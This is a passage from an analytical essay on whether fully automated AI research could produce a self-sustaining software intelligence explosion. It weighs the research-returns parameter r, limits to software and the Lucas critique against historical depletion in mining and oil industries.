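No resource industry came near the bottom of this table. AI research could, if AI did all the work on a fixed stock of chips. Because the table leaves out depletion, even a share of 100% does not guarantee acceleration, which also requires r to be above 1. AI companies have not reached that share. Anthropic, for example, says it does not yet have a system that can design its successor on its own.

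Full automation would also bring a large one-off jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, though the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so progress could speed up sharply for a while even if r were below 1.

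It is unclear how much of this workforce a company could use at once. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before starting on others. He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual growth model, to represent the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds and an r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

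Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. Similarly, the METR note describes the effect of greater AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. No mine set off a self-driven acceleration, but this is weak evidence about fully automated AI research. At the same time, AI's ability to do the research does not show that r is above 1.

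### One kind of depletion instead of two

Miners face poorer rock and also harder inventions. AI researchers face only the second problem, because the inventions themselves are what they use up.

In the extraction formula, this amounts to setting d, the strength of depletion, to zero. Each doubling of cumulative research then divides the unit cost by 2^a, so a is the same quantity as r. AI progress is therefore best compared with mining's technical progress before subtracting the effect of depletion. That progress was substantial in both Australian mining and Canadian asbestos mining, although depletion cancelled most of it. A forecaster who expects AI progress to be as flat as mining's net record is including the effect of depletion, which AI research does not face.

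This moderately favours AI, but it does not give a value for r, because neither study measured how much research the progress took. AI research has also used up some large, easy gains that can be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Whether later ideas are valuable enough to make up for being harder to find depends on the distribution of ideas, which is unknown.

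### Research can open new ground

The forum post that likened science to mining describes people digging outwards from a small cave. If they can dig only along a line, the rock face stays the same size. On a plane, digging out four times the area doubles the length of the face. In three dimensions, digging out eight times as much rock makes the face four times as large. Research may have many more than three dimensions, since one new statistical tool can lead to discoveries in many other fields.

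A larger research frontier lets more people work without duplicating each other's efforts, which would ease Trammell's constraint. It would also explain why old fields look exhausted even if research as a whole is not. The questions still unsolved in those fields are mostly ones that earlier researchers found too hard.

The post's author admits having no proof that research has so many dimensions. The speed contest offers a little evidence for it. One contestant made training 8% faster by borrowing skip connections from a 2015 image-processing design, and later record-holders built on that change. Cunningham and Shetty also think that each human discovery makes room for AI agents to find more, though they leave this out of their model.

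Mining differs from research only in degree, because cheaper drilling has also opened new layers of good rock in the Permian Basin. Past estimates of r already include the effect of new questions, since they reflect how much harder research became even with everything it opened up. New questions are still a reason to think that r might take longer to fall than a simple picture of depletion suggests, but nobody has measured how much longer.

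### Prices and competition

When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which pays for more exploration and persuades some users to switch to aluminium. AI research has no direct counterpart to this price rise, because customers do not pay more for a model when the next improvement is hard to find. AI companies spend according to what they expect to earn and how much they fear falling behind. Chan and colleagues expect a company that automates its research to gain a major competitive edge. They report that the leading companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

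Competition could sustain investment after returns start to fall, but investors could also lose confidence and stop paying, as the funders of the hypothetical mine did. Governments might deliberately slow progress, and Chan and colleagues want them to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

Substitution also works differently. If software improvements become too hard to find, AI companies can buy more chips. AI would then keep improving without a software intelligence explosion, much as farmers kept getting nitrogen after Chilean nitrate lost its market.

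On balance, these incentives could help or hinder AI, but they have little effect on r, because a software explosion would by definition sustain itself without growing outside inputs. The incentives matter more for whether companies reach full automation.

### Months instead of decades

The shale boom came almost forty years after American oil output first peaked. AI research moves much faster. By Tadepalli's figure, its research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. An industry whose research grew by 5% a year would need about 18 years to grow as much. On that scale, the five to sixteen years for which technology outpaced depletion in the oil studies would correspond to about three and a half to eleven months of AI research. The 5% is only an illustration, because the mining studies seldom measured research effort. Still, a burst of AI progress that lasts a year may be no more durable than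 those oil booms were.

Outside help, such as better hardware, may also come too late to matter. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. New chips might not arrive in time to keep the acceleration going if software progress stalled after a few months, and they might not be needed if it continued.

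The speed of a feedback loop does not determine whether it sustains itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because some of the neutrons it needed came out after a delay. If all of them had come out immediately, the same ratio would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The ratio corresponds to an r just above 1, and the delay to the cycle time in Ord's analysis. Faster cycles therefore make an explosion more sudden but do not make r more likely to be above 1.

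### How far away are the limits?

Gold chemists could see how little room for improvement remained after the cyanide process. Software has limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches those limits.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that better software could increase effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Better chip technology could add six more, and making more chips another five. If the recent link between computing power and capability continues, the software gains alone would equal about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. These figures are closer to educated guesses than measurements.

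A simple calculation shows how much the distance matters. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do, that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Software can then improve by the following amounts before r drops below 1:

| Distance to the limit | If r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 factors of ten | 10-fold | 700-fold |
| 13 factors of ten | 150-fold | 1.4 million-fold |
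| 16 factors of ten | 460-fold | 38 million-fold |

Both starting values of r are within the range of published central estimates. If the limit is 13 factors of ten away, the difference between them matters more than moving the limit from 6 to 16 factors of ten does when r starts at 1.2. The starting value and the distance to the limit are both very uncertain, and these uncertainties multiply each other.

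Yudkowsky gives a physical reason to think there is plenty of room to improve on the brain. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. This is good evidence that machines could think much faster than brains, but weaker evidence about a software explosion, which would have to run on existing chips. Ord lists several limits that AI could reach well before any physical one. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm, training data may lack information that some skills require, and the first AI may have flaws that it passes on to its successors.

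Limits certainly exist, so no acceleration can last forever. But until someone can better estimate how far away those limits are, knowing they exist is little help in deciding whether an acceleration will start.

### Should forecasters use past cases at all?

A more basic objection applies to every comparison with the past. Psychologists use the term "outside view" for a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the present one. The outside view often works well. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from a detailed plan, because detailed plans tend to make them too optimistic.

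Yudkowsky counters this with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The American central bank then accepted higher inflation, hoping to lower unemployment, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a past regularity can fail once somebody changes the conditions that produced it, so forecasters should model the underlying causes, which are more likely to stay the same.

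Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers themselves ran on computers, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and speed would in theory become infinite within 36 months. He does not expect this to happen literally, but he argues that a trend set by human engineers is unlikely to continue unchanged when the engineers become a million times faster.

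The Chicago reactor shows how badly a past record can mislead. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps of six inches, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who had only that record would have expected the count to level off again after the last step. Because Fermi understood the mechanism, he correctly predicted before that step that the count would keep climbing.

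Forecasters also disagree about which past cases to use, a problem Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI with Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with farming and industry, each of which brought much faster economic growth. One online commenter placed it among prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. Mines and oil fields are another possible reference class.

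Yudkowsky also objects to counting how often each kind of growth has occurred, because AI's growth curve will not be a random draw from historical ones. This is a fair criticism of the one-in-twenty calculation, which treated six industries as draws from a single pool even though they all relied on people to do their research.

### Direct estimates also depend on the past

Hanson replies that people can invent new theories far too easily. He would trust an idea about the distant future only if it had already proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky accepts part of this argument: he agrees that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

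The direct estimates of r have this problem too, and the Lucas critique also applies to them. They come from years when human researchers did most of the work and companies kept buying more chips. AIs doing research might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they think alike, or less, because they can share code and experiment logs instantly. Either change would alter r. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the underlying growth models only against growth of a few percent a year.

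Tadepalli's estimate shows how heavily such models rely on assumptions. He compares growth in research staff, measured largely since late 2022, with an efficiency trend whose main component covers April 2024 to November 2025. He also assumes that an advance in AI technology always has the same proportional effect on efficiency and on the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research, this enters his model only as a gain in efficiency on that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some forecasters expect.

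The forecast depends as much on the choice of equation as on the data. In the usual model, if r is above 1, the efficiency of the software, A, reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if the speed of progress is instead proportional to A × log A, A still grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. He considers this equation plausible in some cases, for example if each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues.

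Forecasts can differ even when r is the same. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They use average values of 1.40 for λ (the effect of extra researchers) and 1.01 for β (the fishing-out effect), which give an r of 1.39. But a λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which the standard model rules out. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the same speed-up takes about 23 months.

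A claim that returns are diminishing may also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

A direct estimate is still the better starting point for fully automated research, because it includes the feedback that mining lacked. But it is less precise than it looks, since the published intervals mostly leave out the chance that the equation is wrong.

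### What still carries over

The record of mines and oil fields cannot support the claim that AI research will fail to accelerate because no extractive industry did. Nor can it support the claim that technology only keeps pace with depletion, since AI research has no declining ore quality to cancel its gains.

The inferences from mining and energy that rest on arithmetic still hold for AI. As with copper, fast progress in AI while staff and computing power are growing quickly does not show what would happen without that growth. If researchers can choose easier problems, their output can rise without any improvement in technique, as it did when shale companies moved to better rock. A feedback loop that supplies only a small part of the next round's inputs cannot magnify gains by much.

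The warning against extending short trends also still applies, though less strongly. A burst of AI progress may fade as the one after flotation did, but unlike a flotation cell, a more capable AI could start the next burst itself.

The mining record is therefore most useful while people still choose the research problems and do much of the work, because an AI company then has much in common with an oil company that buys better computers. The record becomes less useful as AI takes over more of the research, and it is least useful for the period after full automation, which forecasters most want to know about.
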